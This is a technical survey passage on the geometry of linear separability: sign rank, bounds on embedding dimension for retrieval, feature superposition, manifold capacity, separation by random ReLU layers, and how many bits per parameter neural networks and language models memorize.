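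Alon and colleagues also proved upper bounds, which they offer as theoretical support for linear methods. Every class of VC dimension 1 has sign rank at most 3. For a fixed VC dimension v of 2 or more, the sign rank grows no faster than order N^(1−1/v), so the number of dimensions required grows more slowly than the number of points.

How much support this gives depends on v. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, N^(1−1/v) is 1,000 when v = 2 but about 250,000 when v = 10. A representation with 250,000 dimensions is hardly compact, although it is still below the 500,000 dimensions needed for an even chance of separating a million randomly labeled points.

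### Parity

The standard hard example extends the table above from two binary inputs to n. The inputs have N = 2^n possible combinations of values, and there are equally many parity functions, one for each subset of the inputs. The VC dimension of this class of functions is only n, but a theorem Jürgen Forster published in 2002 implies that its sign rank is at least √N. That is at least 1,024 dimensions for 20 binary inputs and more than 10^15 for 100.

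The margin is also small, even with unlimited dimensions. If all vectors have length 1, the margin for the full parity table is at most 1/√N, or about 0.001 for 20 inputs, by a bound that Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* The simplex lift, which is effectively a lookup table, reaches this limit, so no other feature map can achieve a larger margin. The margin is this small because all the parities must share the same features, whereas any single parity needs only itself as a feature.

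Forster's bound applies only if every entry of the table is right. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) proves that when some errors are allowed, the dimension needed for the parity table grows more slowly than any power of N.

*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine, 2024) gives a simple case in which allowing errors reduces the number of dimensions needed. Suppose each point's label is the majority vote of three hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions. At least two of the three agree with the majority on every point, so for any distribution of points, one of them has an error of at most a third, with no lift to a higher dimension. Representing all such majority votes without error requires a number of dimensions that grows faster than any fixed power of d.

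A margin can reduce the number of dimensions needed to separate most points. If a hyperplane separates points on a unit sphere with a margin of 1/3, a random linear map to a few dimensions keeps most of them separable with high probability. The number required depends on the permitted error and risk of failure, but not on the original dimension.

### Returning every pair of documents

Many search systems have to produce a table of this kind. An embedding model turns each document and each query into a vector, and the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. The query vector thus acts as a hyperplane that separates the returned documents from the rest. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the dimension needed to rank relevant documents first is either the sign rank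 of the relevance table or one less.

They also give a bound that includes a margin. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and for every set of k among n documents, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ above all others. Then

d ≥ ln binom(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

The proof shows that the queries for any two different sets are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits the number of balls, and therefore the number of queries.

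With γ = 0.1, returning every pair requires at least 12 dimensions for a million documents and 17 for a billion. Models with hundreds or thousands of dimensions easily exceed these minimums. Returning every set of 1,000 documents from a billion requires at least 6,177 dimensions, more than the 4,096 in the largest research models, but no search engine has to return every such set.

Without a required margin, five dimensions are enough for every pair, however many documents there are. Number the documents 1 to n and lift document t to (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). For documents i and j, use the query whose score is

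½ − (t − i)²(t − j)².

The score is ½ for those two documents. For any other document, the product is a whole number of at least 1, so the score is −½ or lower. The same construction works for sets of k documents in 2k + 1 dimensions. Weller and colleagues based their original bound on sign rank, and they now acknowledge in an appendix that it depends only on k.

The construction requires high precision because its vectors become very long as n grows, and the margin is tiny once they are scaled to length 1. For a construction of this kind, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of only about 4 · 10⁻¹⁴ with 1,000 documents. They also showed that the best margin in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k) for large k, and that a dimension of order k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to come within a constant factor of the best margin. When k = 2, going from a million documents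 to a billion raises k log(n/k) by only about half. The constants in their proof are far too large to use for choosing an actual dimension, but the result explains why the dimension need not grow as fast as the number of documents.

Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without any text. They adjusted the query and document vectors directly, trying to make every pair of documents retrievable, and added documents until the optimization failed. This happened at 14 documents in 5 dimensions, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. They fitted a cubic curve to these results and extended it to estimate a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They called this the best case for any embedding model.

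The cubic curve reflects the training method rather than a geometric limit, since five dimensions can handle any number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss in place of the original InfoNCE loss. InfoNCE trains the model to score a query's relevant documents above the rest, whereas the sigmoid loss trains it to classify each query-document pair separately as relevant or not. With the sigmoid loss, the dimension needed stayed close to five and hardly depended on the number of documents, and the margins were larger.

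### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short documents, each listing what one person likes. Its 1,000 queries have the form "who likes X?", and each has exactly two relevant documents. The relevant documents all come from the same set of 46, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents. The scores below are recall, the share of relevant documents found among the top results.

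| Model | How it represents a text | Full LIMIT, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embeddings | one vector, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | many vectors | 54.8% | 83.5% |
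| BM25 | word counts | 93.6% | 97.8% |

BM25, a decades-old method that matches words, did best because the queries repeat the documents' wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms, its score on the small version fell by almost 90%.

Weller and colleagues' results suggest that the single-vector models scored low because what they learned in training did not carry over to new queries, rather than because they had too few dimensions. In the experiment without text, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents. A model trained on the test queries placed over 98% of the relevant documents in its top ten with only 32 dimensions. The same model trained on similar queries about other attributes never exceeded 2.8%, even with 1,024. The single-vector models did do better with more dimensions, and Weller and colleagues concluded that dimension fundamentally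 limits such models.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched, for each query, for the vector that best separated the relevant documents from the rest. Across 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors achieved over 95% recall in nearly every case. The search used the correct answers, so this recall is a ceiling that a real system should not be expected to reach.

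Trained query encoders fell far short of it. A Qwen3 model with 2,560 dimensions, fine-tuned on part of LIMIT, answered its training queries perfectly, but its recall on the remaining queries was 6.8%. GTE-ModernColBERT, which compares texts word by word, reached 99.8% on the same test. Wikum and colleagues caution that other ways of training single-vector models might work better.

They also used parity to prove that a good encoder can exist and still be hard to learn. In their artificial task, each document has a binary code. For each query, every bit of the correct document's code is the parity of a hidden set of keywords. A small ReLU network can compute the right query vectors. But a learner that sees the training data only through averages, as gradient-based training does under certain conditions, needs exponentially many averages to beat random guessing. A learner that can examine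 individual examples, however, finds the hidden sets quickly by solving linear equations.

### Storing features in a language model

Many researchers who study the internals of language models assume that a layer represents a text as a sum of vectors, one for each feature present, such as "is a question" or "mentions dogs". They also assume that a linear classifier can read each feature from the layer's activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many neurons d a layer needs to do both for m features, at most k of which are present at once.

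On the order of k² log m neurons are provably enough to represent m features when at most k are present at once. The construction gives each feature a random direction and reads the feature by taking the inner product of the neurons' activation vector with that direction. Other features that are present interfere with the reading, because random directions are not exactly perpendicular. If the inner product of every two directions is below 1/(2k) in absolute value, the total interference stays below ½, so a threshold of ½ tells whether the feature is present. For a million features with up to ten present at once, this construction needs about 22,000 neurons.

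The lower bound is nearly the same, at order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. With too few dimensions, at least one classifier responds noticeably to many features other than its own, and a text that contains k of them can push it over its threshold. The bound holds for binary features with any threshold, and adding a ReLU after the linear readout does not lower it. If the readout can be any nonlinear procedure, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

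These bounds require every combination of k features to be readable, which takes many more neurons than making most combinations readable. In a typical combination the interference partly cancels, so it grows like √k instead of k. With random directions, about 1,100 neurons would be enough to read all million features correctly in most combinations of ten.

The rest of the extra dimensions and lost margin come from requiring the text's vector to be a sum. The table of texts and their features has the same form as the table of queries and their relevant documents, with at most k pluses in each row. If a model could place each text's vector freely, the retrieval results would apply, so 2k + 1 dimensions would be enough to read every feature linearly with a tiny margin, and on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough to do it with a good margin.

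## Separating whole classes instead of single points

Requiring a margin around a point is the same as requiring the hyperplane to miss a small ball centered on it. But photographs of one dog can have feature vectors that lie far apart. The set of all feature vectors that a class or object can produce is its class manifold, and a classifier that recognizes the dog must keep the dog's whole manifold on one side of the hyperplane.

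Cover's theorem counts the separable labelings of finitely many points, but a class manifold, such as all photographs of one dog, usually contains infinitely many. Applying the theorem to ever larger samples does not solve this, because with d fixed, the share of labelings that are separable tends to zero as the number of points grows. However, almost all possible labelings give different labels to photographs of the same dog, so they are irrelevant to separating classes. If all points on a manifold must share a label, P manifolds have only 2^P labelings, and the question is how many of these a hyperplane with d weights can realize.

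### Pairs that must share a label

Rotondo and colleagues extended Cover's proof to points that come in groups. The simplest case has P pairs of points. The angle between the two points of a pair, seen from the origin, is θ for every pair, while the pairs have random positions and orientations. Let C₂(P,d) be the average number of separable labelings that give both points of each pair the same label.

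Now add a new pair. Its first point behaves as in Cover's proof, which gives C₂(P,d) + C₂(P,d−1) labelings of the old pairs and this point. The second point has to take the same label as the first. If some hyperplane that realizes the labeling passes through the second point, that point can take either label, so the required one is available. By the same argument in one dimension fewer, there are C₂(P,d−1) + C₂(P,d−2) labelings of this kind. In the others the second point's label is forced. On average it is the right one in a fraction q = 1 − θ/π of cases, which is the probability that a random hyperplane through the origin does not pass between two points at angle θ. Collecting terms gives

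C₂(P+1, d) = q·C₂(P, d) + C₂(P, d−1) + (1 − q)·C₂(P, d−2).

If the two points of each pair coincide, q = 1 and this is Cover's recurrence.

The solution also has a coin-toss form. As with single points, separation corresponds to at most d − 1 heads, but for pairs there are P − 1 fair tosses and P further tosses of a biased coin, which lands heads with probability θ/π. Each pair therefore produces about ½ + θ/π heads, and for large d the capacity in pairs per weight is

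2 / (1 + 2θ/π).

| Angle between the two points | Pairs per weight |
|---|---|
| 0° | 2 |
| 30° | 1.5 |
| 60° | 1.2 |
| 90° | 1 |
| 120° | 0.86 |
| just under 180° | 0.67 |

When the two points in each pair are 90° apart, a random hyperplane through the origin is equally likely to put them on the same side or on opposite sides, so P pairs are exactly as hard to separate as 2P unrelated points. Rotondo and colleagues trained perceptrons on random pairs and found that the capacity formula was accurate to within 1% in only five dimensions. Physicists had derived the same capacity in 1995 by a different method.

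Unlike Cover's number, C₂ is an average over arrangements. A hyperplane can never give different labels to two segments that cross, for example, but it usually can if they are far apart.

The number of separable labelings also behaves differently as the data grow. For single points it always increases. For pairs it increases at first and then falls, as Pastore and colleagues showed. With three weights, the recursion gives:

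| Number of points or pairs | Single points | Pairs 60° apart (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 22 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 92 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 382 | 0.26 |

An average of 0.26 means that most sets of 20 such pairs have no separable labeling. Even putting every pair in the same class can fail, because these points have no constant coordinate to act as a threshold. Pastore and colleagues identify this disappearance of separable labelings as a second transition, which occurs at more pairs per weight than the capacity.

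For groups of k points, Rotondo and colleagues obtain

1/α = ½ + (1 − q₂) + … + (1 − q_k),

where α is the number of groups per weight. Here q_l is the probability that a random hyperplane with the first l − 1 points of a group on one side has the next point on that side too. A point close to the rest of its group therefore costs almost nothing, and this is why a group can grow without the capacity falling to zero.

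### Points and subspaces as limiting cases

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) develops a theory for manifolds with infinitely many points. It defines manifold capacity as the largest ratio of manifolds to weights, P/d, at which a hyperplane can separate randomly labeled manifolds with high probability when d is large.

If each manifold shrinks to a point, the capacity is Cover's 2. At the other extreme, each manifold fills a flat D-dimensional subspace that does not pass through the origin. The weight vector must then be perpendicular to every direction within each subspace, since otherwise w·x would take both signs on it. If the directions are in general position, this uses up PD of the d weights. The remaining d − PD weights have to separate P points, so exactly C(P, d − PD) labelings are separable. Half of all labelings are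 separable when P = 2(d − PD), which gives a capacity of

2 / (1 + 2D).

For D = 1 this is 2/3, the same as for pairs at almost 180°. Every other D-dimensional manifold has a capacity between these two limits. The number of manifolds that a hyperplane can separate therefore grows in proportion to d, even though each contains infinitely many points.

Cover's formula also gives an exact count for some curved manifolds. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) considers the manifold of all versions of one feature vector under a group of transformations, such as all cyclic shifts of an image. If all these versions are on the positive side of a hyperplane through the origin, so is their average. Conversely, a hyperplane that separates the averages can be tilted until each version has the same score as its average, so that it also separates the manifolds.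 The paper concludes that Cover's formula gives the share of separable labelings when d is replaced by the number of dimensions that the transformations leave unchanged.

This number is only 1 for raw images of 784 pixels, because shifts leave an image unchanged only if all its pixels are equal. The capacity is then two images. If 64 filters produce 64 feature maps that shift along with the image, the number is 64 and the capacity is 128 images, however many pixels there are.

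### Radius and dimension

Between the two limits, capacity depends on a manifold's size and shape. A ball is the easiest case. Suppose that its center is at distance 1 from the origin and that it has radius R and D dimensions. For a random hyperplane, on the scale used for Gardner's margin κ, the center's score is a standard normal variable. The D weights that act within the ball have a combined length of about √D, so the scores of the ball's points extend about R√D to either side of the center's. The ball is therefore about as hard to separate as a single point with a required margin of R√D. After a correction for the length of the vectors, Chung and colleagues obtain

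manifold capacity ≈ α( R√D / √(1 + R²) ),

where α(κ) is Gardner's formula from the previous section.

| Radius R of a 100-dimensional ball | Equivalent margin κ | Separable balls for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single points) | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,710 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 520 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 210 |
| 1 | 7 | 20 |
| infinite (whole subspaces) | – | 10 |

Most of the capacity loss occurs around R = 1/√D. When R is much larger than this, the capacity is roughly (1 + 1/R²)/D, so shrinking the radius raises capacity little until R is below 1, while reducing the dimension always raises it.

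For other shapes, Chung and colleagues define an effective radius and dimension. The maximum-margin weight vector is a weighted sum of "anchor points", one from each manifold's convex hull. A manifold's anchor point moves when the other manifolds move, so random arrangements produce a distribution of anchor points. The effective radius is their root-mean-square distance from the manifold's center. To get the effective dimension, they project the random vector that represents the other manifolds' influence onto the direction of the anchor point, then average the squared length of the projection. If the effective dimension is about five or more, the capacity is close to that of a ball with the same radius and dimension.

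The effective dimension can be much lower than the number of dimensions a manifold spans. A small polytope with 200 corners, two on each of 100 perpendicular axes, has an effective dimension of about 2 ln 100, or 9, because a hyperplane approaching from a random direction first touches a corner, which extends along only one axis. A small ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long has an effective dimension of 14. For an ellipsoid fitted to a class of photographs in the last layer of an image network, the effective dimension is about 15 out of 1,023. If these shapes grow while their centers stay fixed, the effective dimension rises toward the full number of dimensions.

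For pairs, this theory gives exactly the same capacity as the recursion. For larger groups, the recursion is only an approximation, partly because projecting along one point changes the angles between the others. For three points 60° apart, the recursion gives 0.923 groups per weight, and the formula of Chung and colleagues gives 0.919. For three points almost 120° apart, the recursion gives 0.46 and the formula gives 0.40.

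When manifolds differ in shape, the inverse capacity of the whole set is the average of the inverse capacities for each manifold. If half are points and half are ten-dimensional subspaces, the inverse capacity is the mean of 0.5 and 10.5, so the capacity is 0.18. In tasks such as picking out one object among many, only a small fraction f of the manifolds is labelled positive. For points, this raises capacity roughly as 1/(f |ln f|), provided the hyperplane has a free threshold. Capacity for manifolds rises in the same way only if fR² is well below 1.

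### Measuring manifolds as they are

Chung and colleagues assume that the manifolds have independent random orientations. Real classes violate this assumption. For example, dogs and wolves have similar average features and vary in similar ways. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of the theory, GLUE, that works from measured feature vectors.

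Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, describe the measurement. Assign random labels to the P manifolds, project all the feature vectors onto a random subspace, and check whether a hyperplane through the origin separates the projections. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which this succeeds, averaged over labelings and projections, and the capacity is P divided by it. (Their printed definition adds up the probabilities of success over all dimensions. It should add up the probabilities of failure, since otherwise manifolds that are harder to separate would have a higher capacity.)

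A formula avoids most of these trials. Reversing the signs of all vectors in the negative class and then taking all nonnegative combinations of the vectors from both classes gives a cone. The critical dimension is approximately the average squared length of a standard normal vector's projection onto this cone. For P perpendicular points, the cone consists of all vectors whose P coordinates along the points have the required signs. Projecting keeps the coordinates with the required sign, which is half of them on average, so the critical dimension is P/2 and the capacity is again 2.

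GLUE also measures how closely the manifolds' centers and their directions of variation align, neither of which matters in the random model. Researchers use these quantities to track how features change in trained networks.

High GLUE capacity is a stronger property than separability. Every labeling of ten linearly independent points in 512 dimensions is separable, and the same may be true of ten small manifolds, but representations still differ in how far the dimension of their features can be reduced before separation fails. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) contrasts GLUE, which averages over many random subspaces, with support vector machines, which look for the single best hyperplane in the full space.

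### Separating two given classes with random layers

All the results so far concern random labelings, but someone with two particular classes needs to know whether a feature map separates those two. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proves that two layers of ReLU units with random weights and thresholds make two classes linearly separable with high probability. Only the final hyperplane depends on the classes, which can be infinite and intertwined but must lie in a ball of radius 1 and be at least some distance δ > 0 apart.

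The proof first covers each class with small pieces. Each unit in the first layer has a random boundary hyperplane, which passes between two given points at distance δ with a probability roughly proportional to δ. With enough units, many boundaries pass between the centers of any two pieces from opposite classes. Each negative center then has its own hyperplane separating it from all the positive centers, although this does not yet make the classes separable. The layer also roughly preserves the distances between nearby points, so if the pieces are small enough, each whole negative piece has a hyperplane separating it from the entire positive class. The number of units required grows only logarithmically with the number of pieces, though it also depends on the size of the classes.

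The second layer has to produce such hyperplanes by chance. With enough units, each piece of the negative class activates some units that are zero on the whole positive class. The sum of these units is zero on the positive class and greater than zero on the negative class, so a hyperplane separates the two.

Finding a hyperplane that has a whole class on the correct side takes many random draws, because the probability that a draw succeeds falls exponentially with the square of the class's Gaussian width. The Gaussian width is the average, over random normal vectors g, of the largest value of g·x for x in the class. For a D-dimensional ball of radius R centered at the origin, it is about R√D, the same quantity that determines manifold capacity. In the worst case, the squared width is of order d₀, the number of input dimensions, so the second layer needs exponentially many units in d₀. For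 classes that lie in a few k-dimensional subspaces, k replaces d₀ in the exponent. For N points, the squared width is of order ln N, so the number of units is a power of N.

Even for structured data, these bounds are far from practical. The exponent also contains 1/δ⁸, which is 100 million for δ = 0.1. Dirksen and colleagues note that, for finite sets, other constructions can memorize N labels with a number of neurons roughly proportional to N. They expect better proofs to reduce the dependence on δ.

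### Classes that extend to infinity

*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) removed the requirement that the classes be bounded. Liu and Yang first determined which pairs of classes a finite ReLU network can separate with a positive margin, whether or not its weights are random. The condition is that finitely many closed convex sets cover each class, with a positive distance between any two sets that cover opposite classes. Bounded classes meet this condition whenever the distance between them is positive, but unbounded classes may not. For example, the even and odd integers on a line are at distance 1, but if finitely many intervals cover the even integers, at least one of them also contains odd integers.

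The condition is necessary because a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear on each. Within a region, the inputs with a score above a given value form a convex set, and these sets provide the cover. Two hidden layers are always enough. For the i-th positive set and the j-th negative set, choose a linear function with a threshold, ℓᵢⱼ, that is at least t on the first and at most −t on the second, for some t > 0. Then the second-layer unit

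ReLU( t − Σⱼ ReLU(t − ℓᵢⱼ(x)) )

equals t on the i-th positive set and zero on every negative set. Adding these units over all i separates the classes.

One hidden layer is not always enough, as an example from Liu and Yang shows. The classes fill the eight regions of three-dimensional space where every coordinate is at least 1 in absolute value, and a region is positive if the product of the three coordinates is positive. Suppose a network with one hidden layer separates the classes, and let the difference be its score at (1, y, z) minus its score at (−1, y, z), where y and z are very large in absolute value. For almost every direction of (y, z), a unit with any weight on y or z is either on at both points, adding a fixed amount to the difference, or off at both, adding nothing. Replacing (y, z) with (−y, −z) turns the on units off and the off units on, so the differences for (y, z) and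 (−y, −z) have the same sum for almost every direction. But both differences must be positive when yz > 0 and negative when yz < 0, so their sum cannot be the same in both cases.

Random layers can fail at any depth, even on classes that two well-chosen units separate. One example uses three parallel strips in the plane that start at x = 0 and extend infinitely to the right. The negative class is the middle strip, with |y| ≤ ½, and the positive class is the two outer strips, with 1 ≤ |y| ≤ 2. Two ReLU units can compute |y|, and a threshold of ¾ then separates the classes. But a random unit's boundary is parallel to the strips with probability zero, so it crosses them only within some finite distance. Beyond the last crossing, each first-layer unit is either on for all three strips or off for all three. The same holds for each later layer, so far enough to the right the whole network is linear,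 up to a constant. It therefore maps (x, 0) to the midpoint between the images of (x, 1) and (x, −1). This puts a negative point between two positive ones, so no hyperplane can separate the classes.

To rule out such cases, Liu and Yang consider, for each pair of convex sets from opposite classes, the cone of directions from points of one set to points of the other. If the classes are finite unions of closed convex sets at positive distances, and none of these closed cones contains a complete line, then two random layers separate the classes with high probability if they are wide enough. When the number of sets and the other geometric quantities are fixed, the width of each layer needs to grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions the cones span.

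This is a large improvement over exponential growth in the dimension, but it depends on having few convex sets. The bound for the second layer is exponential in the number of negative sets, and a class with an intricate boundary may need very many sets.

Liu and Yang also tested random layers on four flat ellipsoids in an XOR arrangement in 1,024 dimensions. Increasing the spanned dimensions from 32 to 512 while holding the cones' Gaussian width nearly constant did not change the selected layer widths, which were 16 units in the first layer and 24 in the second. When they raised the squared Gaussian width from 0.05 to 3 with the spanned dimensions fixed at 128, the selected width rose from 8 to 56 units in the first layer and from 12 to 256 in the second.

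### What each result assumes and guarantees

Cover's theorem counts how many of all possible labelings are linearly separable, and the count holds for any set of points in general position. The random-layer theorems instead apply to one given labeling and average over random features.

| Result | What must stay on one side | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Single points | General position, fixed features | Exact number of separable labelings |
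| Rotondo and colleagues | Groups of k points | Randomly placed groups | Average number of separable labelings, approximate for k > 2 |
| Chung and colleagues | Whole manifolds | Random orientations and labels, large d | Number of manifolds per weight |
| Dirksen and colleagues | Two bounded classes | Distance of at least δ | Separation with a margin after two random layers |
| Liu and Yang | Two classes, possibly unbounded | Finitely many convex sets at positive distances, no complete line in the cones | The same, with widths that depend on the cones |

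The random-layer theorems come closest to the popular claim that a nonlinear lift makes classes separable, but they require the complete classes to be some distance apart. A training set gives only an upper bound on that distance, because two unseen inputs from opposite classes can be closer together than any such pair in the sample.

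## Networks that learn their own features

A neural network that sorts inputs into two classes ends in a linear classifier, and its earlier layers compute the features φ(x) for that classifier. If training changes only the last layer, φ does not depend on the labels, and Cover's theorem applies to the last layer as it does to any other lift. Ordinary training changes all the layers, so the features depend on the labels and the theorem no longer limits how many points the network can separate.

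### Fitting random labels

Suppose the last layer receives 2,048 features. Counting the threshold, d is 2,049, so a hyperplane has an even chance of separating 4,098 randomly labeled points in general position. For 50,000 such points, the chance is below 1 in 10^11,000.

Yet networks of this width have fitted random labels on far larger datasets. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of standard image collections with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. Inception v3, whose last layer receives 2,048 features, learned the random labels of 95.2% of the 1,281,167 training images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units learned every random label. Neither network did noticeably better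 than guessing on test images. The training settings were the same as for the true labels, and training took longer by only a small constant factor.

With more than two classes, fixed features can fit more images than the figure of 4,098 suggests, because a hyperplane can handle more points when it has to separate a random thousandth of them from the rest than when it has to split them in half. For random points, Gardner's method gives about 119 points per weight when separating a thousandth, or 243,000 images for 2,049 weights. For a random tenth, it gives 3.9 points per weight, or 2,000 images for the smaller network's 513 weights. The last layer only has to give the right class the highest score, which is slightly easier than separating each class from the rest, but fixed features would still fall well short of what both networks achieved.

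The networks succeeded because training fitted φ to the labels. For example, suppose a network has a single final feature, f = |ax + by − c|, which two ReLU units can compute. The last layer has a weight for f and a threshold, so d is 2. For any fixed a, b and c, it can produce at most C(4,2) = 8 labelings of the corners of a square. If training can also choose a, b and c, the network can produce all 16. Setting a = b = c = 1 allows it to produce XOR, because f is then 1 at (0,0) and (1,1) and 0 at the other two corners.

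### Memorization by whole networks

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2N + n weights can give any N distinct points in n dimensions any desired outputs. The construction projects the points onto a line where they all have different positions, and gives each point a unit that switches on just before it. Each unit can then correct the output for its own point without changing the outputs for earlier points. But this takes N hidden units, and N independent features already make every labeling separable, so the proof does not explain how a network with 512 units per layer could fit 50,000 images.

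Cover's count can help here in one special case, when training moves every weight only slightly. The change in the network's output is then approximately the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's change times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. These derivatives depend only on the input and the starting weights, so they act as fixed features, one per weight. The capacity is then at most about two random two-class labels per weight, counting all layers. The network with three hidden layers has 1,735,178 weights, or 35 for each CIFAR-10 image. A random choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so memorizing all the labels takes only about 0.1 bits per weight.

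When the weights move further, theoretical results vary much more widely. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that transformers, the networks behind most language models, need only about √N parameters to memorize N inputs, up to logarithmic factors. This requires extremely precise parameters. A million random two-class labels contain a million bits, so 1,000 parameters would have to hold 1,000 bits each, while real networks usually store each parameter in 16 or 32 bits.

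In experiments, the amount of random data that language models can memorize is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Writing down one such sequence takes 64 · 11 = 704 bits. A code based on a trained model's predictions is shorter if the model has memorized the sequence, and the number of bits saved measures how much it has memorized. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger datasets until the total number of bits memorized stopped rising, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

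Other studies found lower values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fitted a line to the capacities of models of six widths and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen language model. The adapter for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored 2.00 bits per parameter. It might have stored more with a larger dataset, because the measured value was highest for the largest one used.

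| Study | What the model memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Cover's count, for comparison | Random two-class labels, linear classifier | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0–2.2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, adapter only | At least 2.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.78 |

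These are lower bounds, since better-trained models might store more. Basareh and colleagues note that models in an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li stored two bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times and one bit when they saw it 100 times.

Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and looked for the narrowest model that learned them all. They found that the width needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, which seems to contradict proportional growth. But every entity in their data has its own vector in the model's embedding table, so the table grows along with the facts. At 49,920 facts, it contains 99% of the parameters. The facts hold about 700,000 bits, so the 4,617 parameters outside the table could store them alone only if each held about 150 bits.

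Their control experiment supports counting the table's parameters. To store 9,216 facts, the model's width had to be only 6 when the facts were about 9,216 entities, but 45 when they were about 96 entities and the table was much smaller. With all parameters counted, the first model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8.

### Spreading out or flattening

A network could make its classes easier to separate by spreading the features over more dimensions, as Cover's theorem suggests, or by making the region each class occupies smaller and flatter.

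Any gain in linear separability has to come from the activation function, such as the ReLU, that a layer applies to its weighted sums. The sums alone are a linear map of the inputs, so they cannot make an inseparable labeling separable, but they determine the coordinates on which the activation acts.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure partial progress toward linear separability in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. They take a half-space that contains all of one class and as few points of the other as possible. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of intruding points to points in the first class. In controlled tests that started at 0.6, one activation step raised the average score to 0.975 in a favorable setting. An activation can also undo a separation, as ReLUs do when they switch off.

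*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) reports that earlier studies of image networks found class manifolds becoming easier to separate from layer to layer. Chou and colleagues instead followed the last layer during training. They trained the image networks VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and smaller two-layer networks on random clouds of points. A scale factor controlled how much training changed the internal features, from hardly at all (lazy training) to a great deal (rich training).

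Test accuracy rose in both cases, but manifold capacity (the number of class manifolds per dimension that a hyperplane can separate) rose more when training was richer. In the two-layer networks, moderately rich training reduced both the radius and the dimension of the manifolds. Still richer training let the radius grow again but reduced the dimension further, which can increase capacity overall. By the approximation (1 + 1/R²)/D from the previous section, increasing the radius from 1 to 2 while reducing the dimension from 20 to 10 raises capacity from 0.1 to 0.125.

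VGG-11's features kept changing after its accuracy had leveled off. The class manifolds first contracted, then became more aligned with one another, and later became less aligned as they moved apart. But flattening the manifolds of the trained classes can make other classes harder to classify. Chou and colleagues used the features learned from CIFAR-10 to train linear classifiers for the 100 classes of a different dataset. The classifiers' accuracy improved when the network's training was moderately rich and fell sharply when it was richest.

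### Separability while a model reasons

In a language model, separability can also change from one word to the next. Chun and colleagues gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 logical expressions, each with 31 nested operations such as "True and False". The model answered 99.2% correctly when it could write out its steps, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately. For each operation, they divided the model's 256 activation vectors into two groups, or manifolds, by whether the result was true or false, and measured the manifolds' capacity at successive points in the written solution.

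The capacity for an operation peaked just before the model wrote down the result, then quickly fell back close to the level for random labels. It rose again, though less, when a later operation needed the result. Linear classifiers trained on the same activations could still read the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. So after the peak, some direction still separates the two groups fairly well, but the separation no longer survives projection onto a few random dimensions.

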